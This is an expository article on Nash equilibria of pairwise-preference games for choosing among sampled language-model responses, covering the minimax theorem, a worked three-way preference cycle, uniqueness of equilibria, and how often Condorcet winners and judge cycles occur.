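# Nash equilibria of pairwise-preference games for choosing among generated responses

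## Choosing among generated responses by pairwise comparison

A language model generates text by randomly sampling one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so the same prompt can produce many different responses. Choosing one to show a user is easy for an arithmetic problem, because the responses can be checked against the correct answer. Summaries and letters of condolence usually have no such answer, so the best available evidence is which of two versions people prefer when they see them side by side.

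A pairwise-preference game uses such comparisons to choose a response. Two players each offer a response, and each player's payoff is the chance that a person would prefer that player's response to the other's. The proposed choice is the game's Nash equilibrium, which is a response, or a random mixture of responses, that no alternative beats more than half the time.

### Win probabilities, rewards and policies

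For a prompt x and a set of candidate responses, the win probability P(y ≻ y') is the probability that a person drawn at random prefers candidate y to candidate y'. It also depends on x, which the notation omits because the prompt is fixed. For any two candidates, P(y ≻ y') + P(y' ≻ y) = 1, and a response has a win probability of 1/2 against itself. The preference matrix contains these probabilities, with one row and one column per candidate. Each pair needs one comparison, so three candidates need three comparisons and 64 candidates need 2,016. One response beats another when its win probability is above 1/2, and the excess over 1/2 is its margin.

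Polling people on every pair is impractical at that scale, so in practice a preference model takes the prompt and two responses and estimates the win probability. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, describe one way to build such a model, by prompting a language model to say which of two answers it prefers and then training it further on real human comparisons. Some of the estimates will be wrong. Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026), in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, measure the error by averaging the squared difference between estimated and true win probabilities over pairs of sampled responses. If an equilibrium is computed from the matrix of estimated probabilities, no rival beats it according to those estimates, but whether that holds among people depends on how accurate the estimates are.

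The more common approach skips the matrix. A reward model gives each response a single number r(y), and the Bradley-Terry formula converts two such numbers into a win probability:

P(y ≻ y') = σ(r(y) − r(y')), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal rewards give 1/2, a lead of 1 gives about 0.73, and a lead of 2 gives about 0.88. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, derive the formula by assuming that a person perceives each reward with some random error and picks whichever looks larger, and that the errors are independent and follow the standard Gumbel distribution. To fit r, developers collect comparisons and search for the rewards that make the observed choices most likely. Best-of-N then samples N responses and returns the one with the highest reward. Hosseini and colleagues call it the most widely used of the methods that sample several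 responses and rank them.

A few more terms carry over from training to choosing. A policy π is a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. A language model is a policy, since it assigns every possible response a probability (the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before). "Always return y" is also a policy, and so is a coin flip between two responses. The reference model, written π_ref, is the model that the candidates come from or, in training, the model that the new policy has to stay near. The usual measure of nearness is the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

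KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y) log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ),

with the sum running over all responses y. It is zero when the two policies coincide, and it grows as π puts weight on responses that π_ref rarely produces. If the reference model produces three responses equally often, a policy that always returns the first of them has a divergence of log 3, about 1.1.

### The game and its equilibrium

In the preference game each of two players picks a policy without seeing the other's. Each policy then produces a response, and the first player's expected payoff is the average win probability over all the pairs that could come up:

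P(π ≻ π') = Σ Σ π(y) π'(y') P(y ≻ y').

The second player gets 1 − P(π ≻ π'). The payoffs always add up to 1, which makes this a constant-sum game: whatever one player gains, the other loses. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies from which neither player can profit by switching alone. Since both players face the same table of payoffs, they can both play the same policy in equilibrium, and it is this shared policy that the word "equilibrium" will mean from here on. Munos and colleagues write the objective as

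max over π of min over π' of P(π ≻ π').

The formula takes each policy π's win rate against the opponent π' that does best against it, then selects the π for which this worst-case win rate is highest. No policy can have a worst case above 1/2, because an opponent can always copy it, and two copies of the same policy split their wins evenly. An equilibrium's worst case is exactly 1/2, so it wins at least half the time on average against every response. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 guarantees that such a policy exists for any finite preference matrix, sometimes as a single response and sometimes only as a mixture.

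For a policy that falls short of equilibrium, the duality gap says by how much. In the definition that Hosseini and colleagues use, it is the best any opponent can do against π, minus the worst π can do against any opponent:

DualGap(π) = max over π₁ of P(π₁ ≻ π) − min over π₂ of P(π ≻ π₂).

The second term is 1 minus the first, because the opponent that beats π most often is also the one π beats least often. The gap is therefore 2 · max P(π₁ ≻ π) − 1, or twice the amount by which the strongest opponent's win probability exceeds 1/2. To find that opponent, it is enough to check single responses, because a mixed opponent's win probability is an average over the responses it mixes and can't exceed the highest of their win probabilities. The gap is 0 at equilibrium and 1 for a policy that some response always beats.

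### Three responses in a circle

Suppose a model has produced three responses, a, b and c, with P(a ≻ b) = 0.6, P(b ≻ c) = 0.7 and P(c ≻ a) = 0.9. Each entry below is the probability that the row's response is preferred to the column's.

| | against a | against b | against c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| **b** | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| **c** | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

Here a beats b, b beats c, and c beats a. This is a preference cycle, so there is no Condorcet winner, which would be a response that beats both of the others. No assignment of rewards can reproduce the cycle under the Bradley-Terry formula, because the first two win probabilities require r(a) > r(b) and r(b) > r(c), hence r(a) > r(c), while the third requires r(c) > r(a).

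Candidate c has the highest average win probability against the other two candidates (its Borda score), at 0.6, compared with 0.55 for b and 0.35 for a. But b beats c 70% of the time, so a policy that always returns c has a duality gap of 2 × 0.7 − 1 = 0.4. Always returning a has a gap of 0.8, because c beats a 90% of the time. Always returning b is the best single-response policy, with a gap of 0.2, because its strongest opponent, a, beats it 60% of the time.

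Picking one of the three uniformly at random does better than any of these. Against the uniform policy, a wins (0.5 + 0.6 + 0.1) / 3 = 0.4 of the time, b wins about 0.53 and c about 0.57. The strongest opponent is now c, and the gap is 2 × 0.567 − 1, or about 0.13. Including a helps, even though it is the weakest response on average, because a beats b, and b is the response that beats c. Equal weights are still not quite right, because c beats the mixture more than half the time.

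A group of people can produce a cycle even when every member has a consistent ranking. If a third of them rank a over b over c, a third b over c over a, and a third c over a over b, then each response beats the next with probability 2/3. However, such a group could not produce the example's win probabilities of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9. A consistent ranking agrees with at most two of the three preferences in the cycle, so the three probabilities can sum to at most 2, and here they sum to 2.2. The matrix could come from a preference model, or from a group in which some people's own preferences are cyclic. Halving every margin, to give 0.55, 0.6 and 0.7, would make the matrix achievable with consistent rankings. The equilibrium would stay the same, because halving the margins only rescales the payoffs.

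### Where the idea came from

The game is several decades older than language models. In voting theory, the candidates are those in an election, and the win probability is the share of voters who rank one above another. Brandt (2022), in *Stochastic Choice and Dynamics based on Pairwise Comparisons*, traces the randomized Condorcet winner to a 1965 paper by Germain Kreweras. Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, point out that Kreweras used only the sign of each majority margin, so a 51% majority counted as much as a 90% one. Brandl and Brandt (2026), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited*, therefore credit Kreweras with a "majoritarian version" and Peter Fishburn with the general concept. Fishburn (1984), in *Probabilistic Social Choice Based on Simple Voting Comparisons*, independently defined it as a lottery over the alternatives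 that is "socially as preferred as every other lottery", and the name maximal lottery dates from that work. Economists, mathematicians, political scientists and computer scientists later rediscovered it, mostly under other names. Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015) introduced it to machine learning in *Contextual Dueling Bandits*, which studies a learner that repeatedly picks two actions, such as two rankings of search results, and observes only which one the user prefers. Most earlier work on that problem had assumed a Condorcet winner. Dudík and colleagues dropped the assumption and sought a randomized policy that beats or ties every other, which they named a von Neumann winner. Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, call the same thing a minimax winner. Munos and colleagues made the equilibrium a training target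 for language models.

### Choosing at answer time and choosing in training

Preference games can be applied to language models at two points, one of which is when the model answers a prompt. For this, Hosseini and colleagues propose a procedure called Best-of-Nash, which follows the outline of Best-of-N until the last step. The system samples N responses from the reference model, and the preference model estimates a win probability for every pair. The system then computes an equilibrium of the resulting matrix and draws one response from it. In the example above, N is 3 and the table is the matrix.

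Pairwise comparison is attractive because it doesn't require changing the model's weights. Hosseini and colleagues have in mind models that outsiders can reach only through a paid interface and cannot retrain. However, each prompt requires N responses and N(N − 1)/2 comparisons, whereas Best-of-N needs only N rewards for the same responses.

Any selection method is also limited by the sample, and the equilibrium can reweight only responses that the reference model has produced. Suppose a fourth response, d, beats each of a, b and c 80% of the time, and the reference model produces it once in a thousand tries. If a sample missed d, the equilibrium over a, b and c would have a gap of 0 within the sample, but a gap of 0.6 once d counts as an opponent. Hosseini and colleagues measure this limit with coverage, the average of π(y) / π_ref(y) over responses drawn from π. For a policy that always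 returns d, coverage is 1,000, which is also about how many samples it takes, on average, to see d once.

In training, the candidates are all possible responses, so the matrix is too large to write down. Zeng and colleagues give the vocabulary of Llama 3, an openly released model, as 128,000 tokens, which allows more than 10^510 different sequences of 100 tokens. The players' policies are therefore language models, and the training procedure has to improve one without using the whole matrix. In the method of Munos and colleagues, the model being trained and an opponent policy each produce a response to the same prompt. The preference model estimates the probability that the trained model's response wins, and this estimate is the reward used to adjust the trained model's weights. The choice of opponent has a large effect on whether this process converges.

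Training does the work of comparing responses before the model is used, so the finished model can answer a prompt by generating a single response in one pass. It also needs no extra step to play a mixed policy, because a language model is already a probability distribution over responses and sampling from it plays that policy. But training is less exact than solving a game over a fixed set of candidates. A computer can solve the game for three candidates, or 64, to any desired precision, whereas a training run produces one set of weights for all prompts. Munos and colleagues therefore define the payoff as an average over prompts. In principle, that average splits into a separate game for each prompt, because a policy may respond differently to each. In a real network, the prompts share weights, so an adjustment that brings the model closer to equilibrium on one prompt can move it away on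 another.

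## When the equilibrium is one response and when it is a mixture

Whether the equilibrium of a preference game is a single response depends only on which candidates beat which. If every candidate loses to some other, the equilibrium is a mixture, and the sizes of the margins determine its weights.

### Why an equilibrium always exists

The minimax theorem answers a question about the order of play. Suppose the first player has to announce a policy, and the second player then chooses the best reply to it. The most that the first player can secure is

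v = max over π of min over π' of P(π ≻ π').

If the second player announces and the first replies, the first player gets

w = min over π' of max over π of P(π ≻ π').

Replying is never worse than announcing, so w is at least v. When players can announce only single responses, the difference can be large. In the three-way cycle of a, b and c, the safest announcement is b, which wins 40% of the time against its best reply, while a player who replies can always win at least 60%. Von Neumann proved that the advantage of replying disappears once players may announce mixtures, so v = w for every finite table of payoffs. The opponent then learns the probabilities but not which response will be drawn.

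The value of the game follows from its symmetry, as Brandt shows for the equivalent game in which payoffs sum to zero. Since P(π ≻ π') = 1 − P(π' ≻ π), the second formula becomes

w = 1 − (max over π' of min over π of P(π' ≻ π)).

The expression in brackets is v with the players' names swapped, so w = 1 − v. Since v = w, v must be 1/2. Some policy attains the maximum in v, and it wins at least half the time against every opponent, so it is an equilibrium.

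A policy π is an equilibrium exactly when P(y ≻ π) is at most 1/2 for every candidate y. Checking single responses is enough because no mixture of them does better against π than the best one does alone. With 64 candidates, this means computing 64 averages, one for each candidate's win rate against π. Thananopavarn (2024), in *Nash Equilibria of Rock Paper Scissors Variants*, proves the same test for games in which one move in every pair always beats the other.

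It follows from the test that every response in an equilibrium mixture wins exactly half the time against the mixture, and every response outside it wins half the time or less. A policy π wins exactly half the time against a copy of itself, and this 1/2 is the average of P(y ≻ π) over the responses y that π returns. If π is an equilibrium, none of these probabilities is above 1/2, so they can average 1/2 only if each equals 1/2.

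### When a single response is enough

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that when no two candidates tie, a pure equilibrium exists if and only if there is a Condorcet winner. The Condorcet winner is then the only equilibrium, pure or mixed.

The proof is short. If always returning y* is an equilibrium, no candidate beats y*, and since there are no ties, y* must beat every other candidate. Conversely, if y* beats every other candidate, none of them wins more than half the time against it, so y* passes the test. For uniqueness, take any policy π that sometimes returns something else. The win probability of y* against π is

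P(y* ≻ π) = π(y*) · 1/2 + Σ π(y) P(y* ≻ y),

where the sum runs over the other candidates. Each P(y* ≻ y) is above 1/2, and at least one of them has positive weight, so the total is above 1/2 and π fails the test. Even a small departure counts. If π returns y* 90% of the time and otherwise returns a response that y* beats 60% of the time, y* wins 51% of the time against π.

Liu and colleagues build on a result that allows ties, from *Pure Strategy Equilibria in Symmetric Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper, 2011). A symmetric zero-sum game has a pure equilibrium exactly when it is not a generalized rock-paper-scissors matrix, which is a game where every action loses to at least one other. A game with only two candidates always has a pure equilibrium, because the two cannot both lose to each other.

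With ties, a response that loses to no other is a pure equilibrium, but it may not be the only equilibrium. Suppose that in the running example c tied with a, so that P(c ≻ a) were 0.5 instead of 0.9. Always returning a would then be an equilibrium, because a also beats b. But returning a two-thirds of the time and c one-third of the time would be an equilibrium too. Against this mixture, a and c each win half the time, and b wins 0.4 × 2/3 + 0.7 × 1/3 = 0.5. Mixtures of a and c with less weight on c are also equilibria, but those with more than a third on c are not, because b beats them more than half the time.

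Duersch and colleagues also give a condition that guarantees a pure equilibrium. Suppose the candidates can be ordered, say from shortest to longest, so that against any fixed opponent, a response between two others is at least as likely to win as the worse of the two. Then at least one response loses to no other.

If no response in the line loses to an earlier one, the last response is unbeaten. Otherwise, some response q is the first to lose to an earlier response k, and the response p just before q is unbeaten. No earlier response beats p, because q is the first to lose to an earlier one. No later response beats p either. The win probability against k is 1/2 at k and lower at q, so with a single peak it stays below 1/2 from q onward, and k beats every response x in that range. Against x, k wins more than half the time and x wins exactly half. Since p is either k or between k and x, it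 also wins at least half the time.

The cycle of a, b and c has no unbeaten response, so no ordering of the three can make preferences single-peaked. Single-peaked preferences are plausible if the candidates differ mainly along one dimension, such as length. They are less plausible when one response is more accurate, another kinder and a third better organized.

### Solving the three-way cycle

In the running example a beats b by a margin of 0.1, b beats c by 0.2, and c beats a by 0.4. Each response loses to another, so the equilibrium has to be a mixture. It can't be a mixture of two, because one of the two beats the other and would win more than half the time against any mixture of them. All three responses therefore have positive weight, and each must win exactly half the time against the mixture. In terms of margins, its gains and losses must cancel:

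- for a: 0.1 π(b) − 0.4 π(c) = 0, so π(b) = 4 π(c);
- for b: 0.2 π(c) − 0.1 π(a) = 0, so π(a) = 2 π(c).

The weights sum to 1, so 7 π(c) = 1, and the equilibrium is (2/7, 4/7, 1/7) for a, b and c. The original table of win probabilities confirms it:

- a wins 0.5 × 2/7 + 0.6 × 4/7 + 0.1 × 1/7 = 3.5/7 = 0.5;
- b wins 0.4 × 2/7 + 0.5 × 4/7 + 0.7 × 1/7 = 3.5/7 = 0.5;
- c wins 0.9 × 2/7 + 0.3 × 4/7 + 0.5 × 1/7 = 3.5/7 = 0.5.

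The same steps solve any three-way cycle and show that each response's weight is proportional to the margin between the other two. Here those margins are 0.2 for a, 0.4 for b and 0.1 for c. The rule also fits Brandt's example, in which the first alternative always beats the second, the second beats the third with probability 2/3, and the third beats the first with probability 5/6. The margins are 1/2, 1/6 and 1/3, and the equilibrium is (1/6, 1/3, 1/2). If all three margins are equal, as in the group split evenly among three rankings, each response gets a third.

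Under this rule, a response can, oddly, lose weight by doing better in a comparison. Suppose people came to prefer c to a every time, rather than 90% of the time. The margin between c and a would rise from 0.4 to 0.5, and the weights of a, b and c would become 1/4, 5/8 and 1/8. The equilibrium would return c slightly less often, even though c would do no worse against b. With c stronger against a, the mixture needs more of b, which beats c, to keep c from winning more than half the time.

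### Adding a fourth response

Suppose the sample also contains a response d that beats each of a, b and c, but only 52% of the time. The other three still form a cycle, and c still beats a 90% of the time. But d is a Condorcet winner, so the equilibrium now puts all its probability on d. The old mixture has a duality gap of 0.04, because d beats it 52% of the time. Liu and colleagues use a similar four-response matrix to show that a preference cycle doesn't always lead to a mixed equilibrium. If one response beats all the others, the equilibrium is that response alone, even when the others form a cycle.

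The equilibrium weight on d jumps from 0 to 1 as its win probability against each of the three passes 1/2. If d won only 48% of the time against each, it would lose to the old mixture and get no weight. If it won exactly half the time, every blend of d with the old mixture would be an equilibrium.

A fourth response can also be strong and still get nothing. In place of d, take a response e that beats a and c 80% of the time each, but wins only 25% of the time against b. Against the old mixture e wins

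0.8 × 2/7 + 0.25 × 4/7 + 0.8 × 1/7 = 3.4/7, or about 0.49,

so the old mixture is still the equilibrium. This is so even though all four responses now lie on one cycle: a beats b, b beats e, e beats c, and c beats a. Liu and colleagues give another four-response cycle of this sort, in which three responses get a third each and the last gets nothing.

A newly sampled response displaces the current equilibrium only if it beats that equilibrium more than half the time. Checking this requires comparing the new response only with the responses in the mixture.

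### How many equilibria, and how many responses in each

If π and π' are both equilibria, so is any mixture of the two, because a response that wins at most half the time against each wins at most half the time against the mixture. The equilibria therefore form a convex set, and a game has either one equilibrium or infinitely many. Brandl (2016), in *The Distribution of Optimal Strategies in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, shows that games with more than one equilibrium are exceptional, and that a unique equilibrium always gives positive probability to an odd number of responses.

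Both facts come from the table of margins, which is skew-symmetric (the entry for y against y' is minus the entry for y' against y). Let M be the part of the table that covers only the responses in an equilibrium mixture. Each of these responses has an average margin of zero against the mixture, so multiplying M by the mixture's weights gives zero in every row. A table with an inverse can't turn nonzero weights into zeros, so M has no inverse and its determinant is 0.

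For an odd number n of responses, this is no restriction. Transposing a matrix leaves its determinant unchanged, and for a skew-symmetric matrix transposing is the same as flipping every sign, so

det M = det(−M) = (−1)ⁿ det M = −det M,

which forces det M = 0. For an even number, the determinant is 0 only by coincidence. With two responses it is the square of their margin, which is 0 only if they tie. With four it is the square of

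m₁₂m₃₄ − m₁₃m₂₄ + m₁₄m₂₃,

where m₁₂ is the margin of the first response over the second, and so on. Unless the margins happen to satisfy an equation like this exactly, every equilibrium uses one response, or three, or some larger odd number. The symmetry of the game is essential here. Matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, has a unique equilibrium that mixes two actions.

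Having more than one equilibrium also requires a coincidence, by an argument that uses the same determinants. If there are two equilibria, the straight line through them has a last point that is still an equilibrium. Some response with zero weight in that policy wins against it exactly half the time. The margin table for the responses in the mixture then has determinant 0, and so does the table with this extra response added. One of the two tables has an even size, and an even-sized table has determinant 0 only by coincidence.

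A stronger guarantee holds for votes from a panel with an odd number of members: if each member chooses between the two responses in every pair, the equilibrium is unique. *A theorem on symmetric two-player zero-sum games* (Laffond, Laslier and LeBreton, 1997) proves that the equilibrium is unique whenever all the payoffs off the diagonal are odd integers, extending a 1992 theorem by Fisher and Ryan for payoffs of 1 or −1. With 11 members, for example, the votes for a response minus the votes against it are always an odd number. The theorem applies because using these differences as payoffs only rescales the margins.

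A parity argument explains why, and Thananopavarn uses a similar one for games with certain winners. Replacing every odd entry with 1 doesn't change whether the determinant is odd or even. For a table of even size n, with zeros on the diagonal and ones elsewhere, the determinant is n − 1 up to sign, which is odd. The original determinant is therefore also odd and can't be 0. Two equilibria would require a determinant of 0, so there can't be two. There is no such guarantee if the judge can declare a tie, because a tie puts a 0 off the diagonal.

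Brandl also calculates how large the mixtures are when the matrix is random. If the margins are independent and continuous, and each is as likely to favor one response as the other, every odd-sized set of candidates has the same chance of being the set the equilibrium uses. On average, that set contains half the candidates, or 32 out of 64. Real candidates probably differ more in quality than this assumes. If most people think certain responses are better than others, the margins lean toward those responses and the result no longer applies.

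### Two responses that almost tie

Suppose two responses, d and f, each beat a, b and c, and d beats f an estimated 50.1% of the time. The equilibrium returns d every time. If that estimate changes to 49.9%, the equilibrium returns f every time. Liu and colleagues assume that there are no ties. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) justifies the same assumption on the grounds that an odd number of labelers cannot tie and that a more precise comparison can always resolve a tie. That is true in principle, but measuring a small margin precisely takes many comparisons. The standard error of a win rate near 1/2, measured over N independent comparisons, is about 0.5/√N, so N has to be about a million for a margin of 0.001 to be two standard errors from zero. A panel of 101 people will always produce a winner, but if it splits 51 to 50, one person's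 change of mind reverses the result.

The mistake is tiny as measured by the duality gap, which is only 0.002 for a system that keeps returning d after the estimate has changed. More generally, if no entry of the matrix changes by more than ε, the old equilibrium has a gap of at most 2ε in the new game. Users may still notice the difference, because if d and f give opposite advice, a tiny change in the estimate determines which advice everyone gets.

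A pure equilibrium is stable against estimation errors when the majorities are not close to ties. Shi and colleagues point out that a Condorcet winner remains the equilibrium as long as each estimated majority favors the correct response, however wrong its estimated size. Only the winner's own comparisons have to be right, because errors in comparisons among the other responses don't affect whether it beats them.

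Mixtures usually shift gradually. If P(a ≻ b) rises from 0.60 to 0.61 in the running example, c's weight goes from 0.143 to 0.155, and the other two fall slightly. Brandt notes that the set of equilibria is upper hemicontinuous in the matrix, meaning that if a sequence of matrices converges and their equilibria converge to a policy, that policy is an equilibrium of the limiting matrix. A jump can therefore happen only at a matrix with more than one equilibrium. The running example has more than one when P(c ≻ a) = 0.5. As P(c ≻ a) falls toward 0.5, the weights of a, b and c approach 2/3, 0 and 1/3. Once it drops below 0.5, a beats both of the others, and c's weight of 1/3 moves to a.

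The equilibrium can also jump from one mixture to another. Zhou (2026), in *Equilibrium Fluctuations and Exact Ties in Random Matrix Games*, gives a game with four actions. The third beats the first but loses to the second by twice as much, the fourth beats the second but loses to the first by twice as much, and the third and fourth tie. If the first and second also tie, any mixture of those two that gives each a probability between one-third and two-thirds is an equilibrium. If the first beats the second by a tiny margin, the equilibrium is unique, with a probability of about two-thirds on the first, one-third on the second and a very small probability on the third. By symmetry, if the second beats the first by a tiny margin, the second gets about two-thirds and the first about one-third. Reversing one near tie therefore moves about a third of the probability, even though both actions stay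 in the mixture.

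## How often no single response beats all the others

If one response beats all the others (a Condorcet winner), the equilibrium always selects it, so there is no mixture to compute. How often such a winner exists depends on the judge. Liu and colleagues prove that when a fixed number of people rank the responses at random, a Condorcet winner becomes less likely as the number of responses grows. Hosseini and colleagues used a preference model as the judge and found a Condorcet winner in at least 73.8% of samples of 64 responses.

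### Cycles at the top and cycles lower down

A cycle among weak responses does not affect the equilibrium. Liu and colleagues show that when no two responses tie, they can be divided into tiers in exactly one way such that every response in a higher tier beats every response in a lower one, and each tier is either a single response or a group that forms a cycle. The equilibrium uses only the top tier. This is because an equilibrium of the game restricted to that tier wins at least half the time against each top-tier response and more than half the time against every other response, so it beats any policy that sometimes returns a lower-tier response.

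Response d, which beats each of a, b and c 52% of the time, is the top tier by itself, and the cycle of a, b and c is the tier below. A cycle makes the equilibrium mixed only if it is in the top tier. With three candidates, a cycle includes all of them and so is always in the top tier, but with four or more it may be in a lower one, so cycles can be far more common than mixed equilibria.

### What random rankings predict

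Liu and colleagues study a model in which m labelers each rank all n responses without ties. The win probability of y over y' is the share of labelers who rank y higher. The rankings are drawn independently, in one of two ways.

Under the simpler assumption, which voting theorists call impartial culture, all n! rankings are equally likely, so no response is better than any other and the labelers have no tastes in common. The Luce model allows some responses to be better by giving each one a positive weight. A labeler draws the first-place response with probability proportional to its weight, then draws the second-place response from those remaining in the same way, and so on. The theorems require bounded weights, which means every weight lies between two fixed positive numbers A and B, however many responses there are.

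With at least three labelers and three responses, the probability of at least one cycle is at least 1 − c₁exp(−c₂n), where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants that depend on m, A and B under the Luce model. Cycles become nearly certain as n grows because there are more triples of responses that could form one. Three labelers can rank three responses in 6³ = 216 ways, and 12 of these produce a cycle, so under impartial culture the probability is 1/18. Sixty-four responses contain 21 non-overlapping triples, and the chance that none of these is cyclic is (17/18)^21, or about 30%. With overlapping triples included, there are 41,664, and about 2,300 of them are cyclic on average.

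The chance of a Condorcet winner falls more slowly, like

n^(1 − m/⌈m/2⌉)

up to logarithmic factors, where ⌈m/2⌉ is m/2 rounded up. For three labelers, ⌈3/2⌉ = 2 and the exponent is 1 − 3/2 = −1/2. The chance is therefore roughly proportional to 1/√n, and it halves when the number of responses quadruples. The exponent is −2/3 for five labelers, approaches −1 for large odd panels, and is exactly −1 for every even panel.

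A rough calculation shows where the −1/2 comes from. Suppose the three labelers rank another response above y with probabilities a, b and c. That response beats y if at least two labelers rank it higher, which has probability ab + bc + ca − 2abc. For y to beat all n − 1 other responses, this probability has to be around 1/n or less, so a, b and c typically have to be around 1/√n. The chance that a given response ranks this high with all three labelers is about (1/√n)³ = n^(−3/2). Any of the n responses could do this, so the probability that one of them beats all the others is about n × n^(−3/2) = n^(−1/2).

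Under impartial culture with three labelers, the exact chance that one of n responses beats all the others is n times the integral of (1 − ab − bc − ca + 2abc)^(n−1), with a, b and c each running from 0 to 1. The chance is 17/18 for three responses and about 32% for 64. With a very large panel of labelers, the chance for 64 responses is about 13%.

Liu and colleagues also simulated preferences among three responses without assuming how individuals form their rankings. Three responses can be ranked in six ways, so a population can be described by the share of people who hold each ranking. When they drew these shares at random, about 6% of the resulting populations had cyclic majorities (the exact probability is 1/16). So even if every mix of opinions were equally likely, a mixed equilibrium would be the exception with three responses.

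### The samples of 64 responses

Hosseini and colleagues compared Best-of-Nash with choosing the response that has the highest Borda score, using the same preference matrix for both. The two methods performed similarly, so the researchers checked how often the Borda winner was also a Condorcet winner. It was in 73.8% of their 64-response samples, and in those cases both methods return the same response.

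The true share of samples with a Condorcet winner may be higher, because a Condorcet winner doesn't always have the highest Borda score. Response d, for example, has a Borda score of 0.52 against a, b and c, while c scores (0.9 + 0.3 + 0.48)/3 = 0.56. The check would have counted that sample as a failure, although its equilibrium is pure. So at most 26.2% of the samples had a mixed equilibrium.

LLaMA3-PM, a preference model with 8 billion parameters, judged the responses instead of people. It compared each pair in only one order, and the procedure set the opposite entry to 1 minus the estimate. The two entries therefore sum to 1, but if the model tends to favor the response shown first, that bias remains in the matrix.

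Even a very reliable judge could miss a winner this often. If one response really is better than its 63 rivals, and the judge gets each comparison right 99.5% of the time, independently, the chance that it gets all 63 right is 0.995^63, or about 73%. With eight candidates, the best response has only seven rivals, and the chance is 97%. The 73.8% figure therefore applies only to samples of 64, and a smaller sample should have a winner more often.

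### Why the theorem and the measurement disagree

Most of the disagreement comes from the size of the panel. Under the Luce model, a single labeler ranks y above y' with probability λ(y)/(λ(y) + λ(y')), where λ(y) is the weight of response y. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with log λ as the reward. The population of labelers therefore has no cycles, and its Condorcet winner is the response with the largest weight. The cycles in the theorem arise because a small panel is a noisy sample of that population.

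The simulations by Liu and colleagues show roughly how large this noise is. They used panels of three to six labelers and between 100 and 400 responses. One response had a weight of up to e^0.5, about 1.65, and all the others had a weight of 1. At a weight of 1.65, a single labeler prefers the better response to any given rival 62% of the time, but in a panel of three, each rival still has a 32% chance of winning the majority. Among 64 responses, about 20 of the 63 rivals would beat the better response with a panel of three, and almost none would with 1,001 labelers.

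A preference model is meant to estimate the win probability in the whole population, so it corresponds to a very large panel. Its errors differ from the sampling errors of a three-person poll. The theorem fixes the number of labelers, m, and lets the number of responses, n, grow. Liu and colleagues leave open what happens when both grow together. If the number of responses is fixed and one has a larger weight than the rest, adding labelers makes a Condorcet winner almost certain.

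The bounds on the weights matter too. If all weights must stay between A and B, then as the sample grows, more and more responses have weights just below the best one's. Real responses can differ by much more than that. A summary that invents a fact or stops halfway through a sentence will lose to a sound one with nearly every reader. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ELSPR*, cite a 65.7% agreement rate among human annotators on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of open-ended instructions, as evidence of how often people disagree. But two people with random rankings would agree only 50% of the time, and 65.7% is about what one would expect if three-quarters of people took the same side on each pair. Those pairs come from different language models, though, and 64 responses from one model are probably closer in quality.

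Some shared taste among the labelers is not enough to make a Condorcet winner likely. Liu and colleagues let one member of a five-person panel hold any ranking, and the chance of a Condorcet winner still tends to zero as the number of responses grows. But if a majority of the panel ranks the same response first, that response is the Condorcet winner.

Finally, the theorem describes the rate that eventually holds as responses are added, and 64 responses are far from that limit. Its upper bound on the probability contains the factor (2B/A)^(2m) and several powers of log n. For three labelers and 65 responses of equal weight, the bound exceeds 300,000, so it rules out nothing. The 32% and 13% calculated above are better guides to what random rankings imply for samples of this size, and both are far below 73.8%.

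### How often model judges contradict themselves

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) counted cycles directly in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*. They took answers to the same AlpacaEval prompts from three language models at a time and had another model judge each pair. The judge saw each pair in both orders, twice per order, and the results were averaged. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, preferences were non-transitive on 4.0% of prompts when the three models differed widely in ability, and on 8.5% when they were close. With the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo, the figure was between 21% and 23% for every set of models.

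A judge that flipped a fair coin for each pair among three responses would produce a cycle 25% of the time, since two of the eight possible outcomes are cyclic. GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate was not much lower. Xu and colleagues suspect that it could not tell the responses apart and chose according to its biases.

Even the low GPT-4-Turbo rates would produce many cycles in a large sample. If 4% of the triples among 64 responses were cyclic, there would be about 1,700 cycles of three, and at 8.5% there would be about 3,500. Random rankings by three labelers give about 2,300. The theorem's claim that cycles are nearly unavoidable in large samples is thus probably true of real judges as well. In the real samples, unlike the random ones, the best response is usually not part of a cycle.

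Yu and colleagues report a much larger number, 67.96%, for the judge Qwen2.5-Max, but it is the share of answers that belong to a loop of wins and ties. They compared seven answers per prompt, judging each pair in both orders and recording a tie whenever the two verdicts conflicted. Suppose a beats b, b beats c, and the judge's verdict on a and c depends on the order. All three answers count as non-transitive, but nothing beats a, so always returning a is an equilibrium. A loop also counts equally whether it is among the best answers or the worst.

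Other papers define inconsistency differently. *TrustJudge* (2025) also counts violations of transitivity that involve ties, such as when a judge rates x equal to y and y equal to z but prefers x to z. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) counts the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change for the rest to fit a ranking. Both measures count contradictions whether or not they involve the best response, so neither shows how often the equilibrium is mixed.

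### Bias, noise and real disagreement

Xu and colleagues found that position bias, a judge's tendency to favor the answer in a particular slot, is a substantial but not the only cause of the measured non-transitivity. For stronger judges, averaging over both answer orders reduced the bias by 17% to 44% compared with assigning the order at random. The GPT-4-Turbo figures of 4.0% and 8.5% were measured after averaging.

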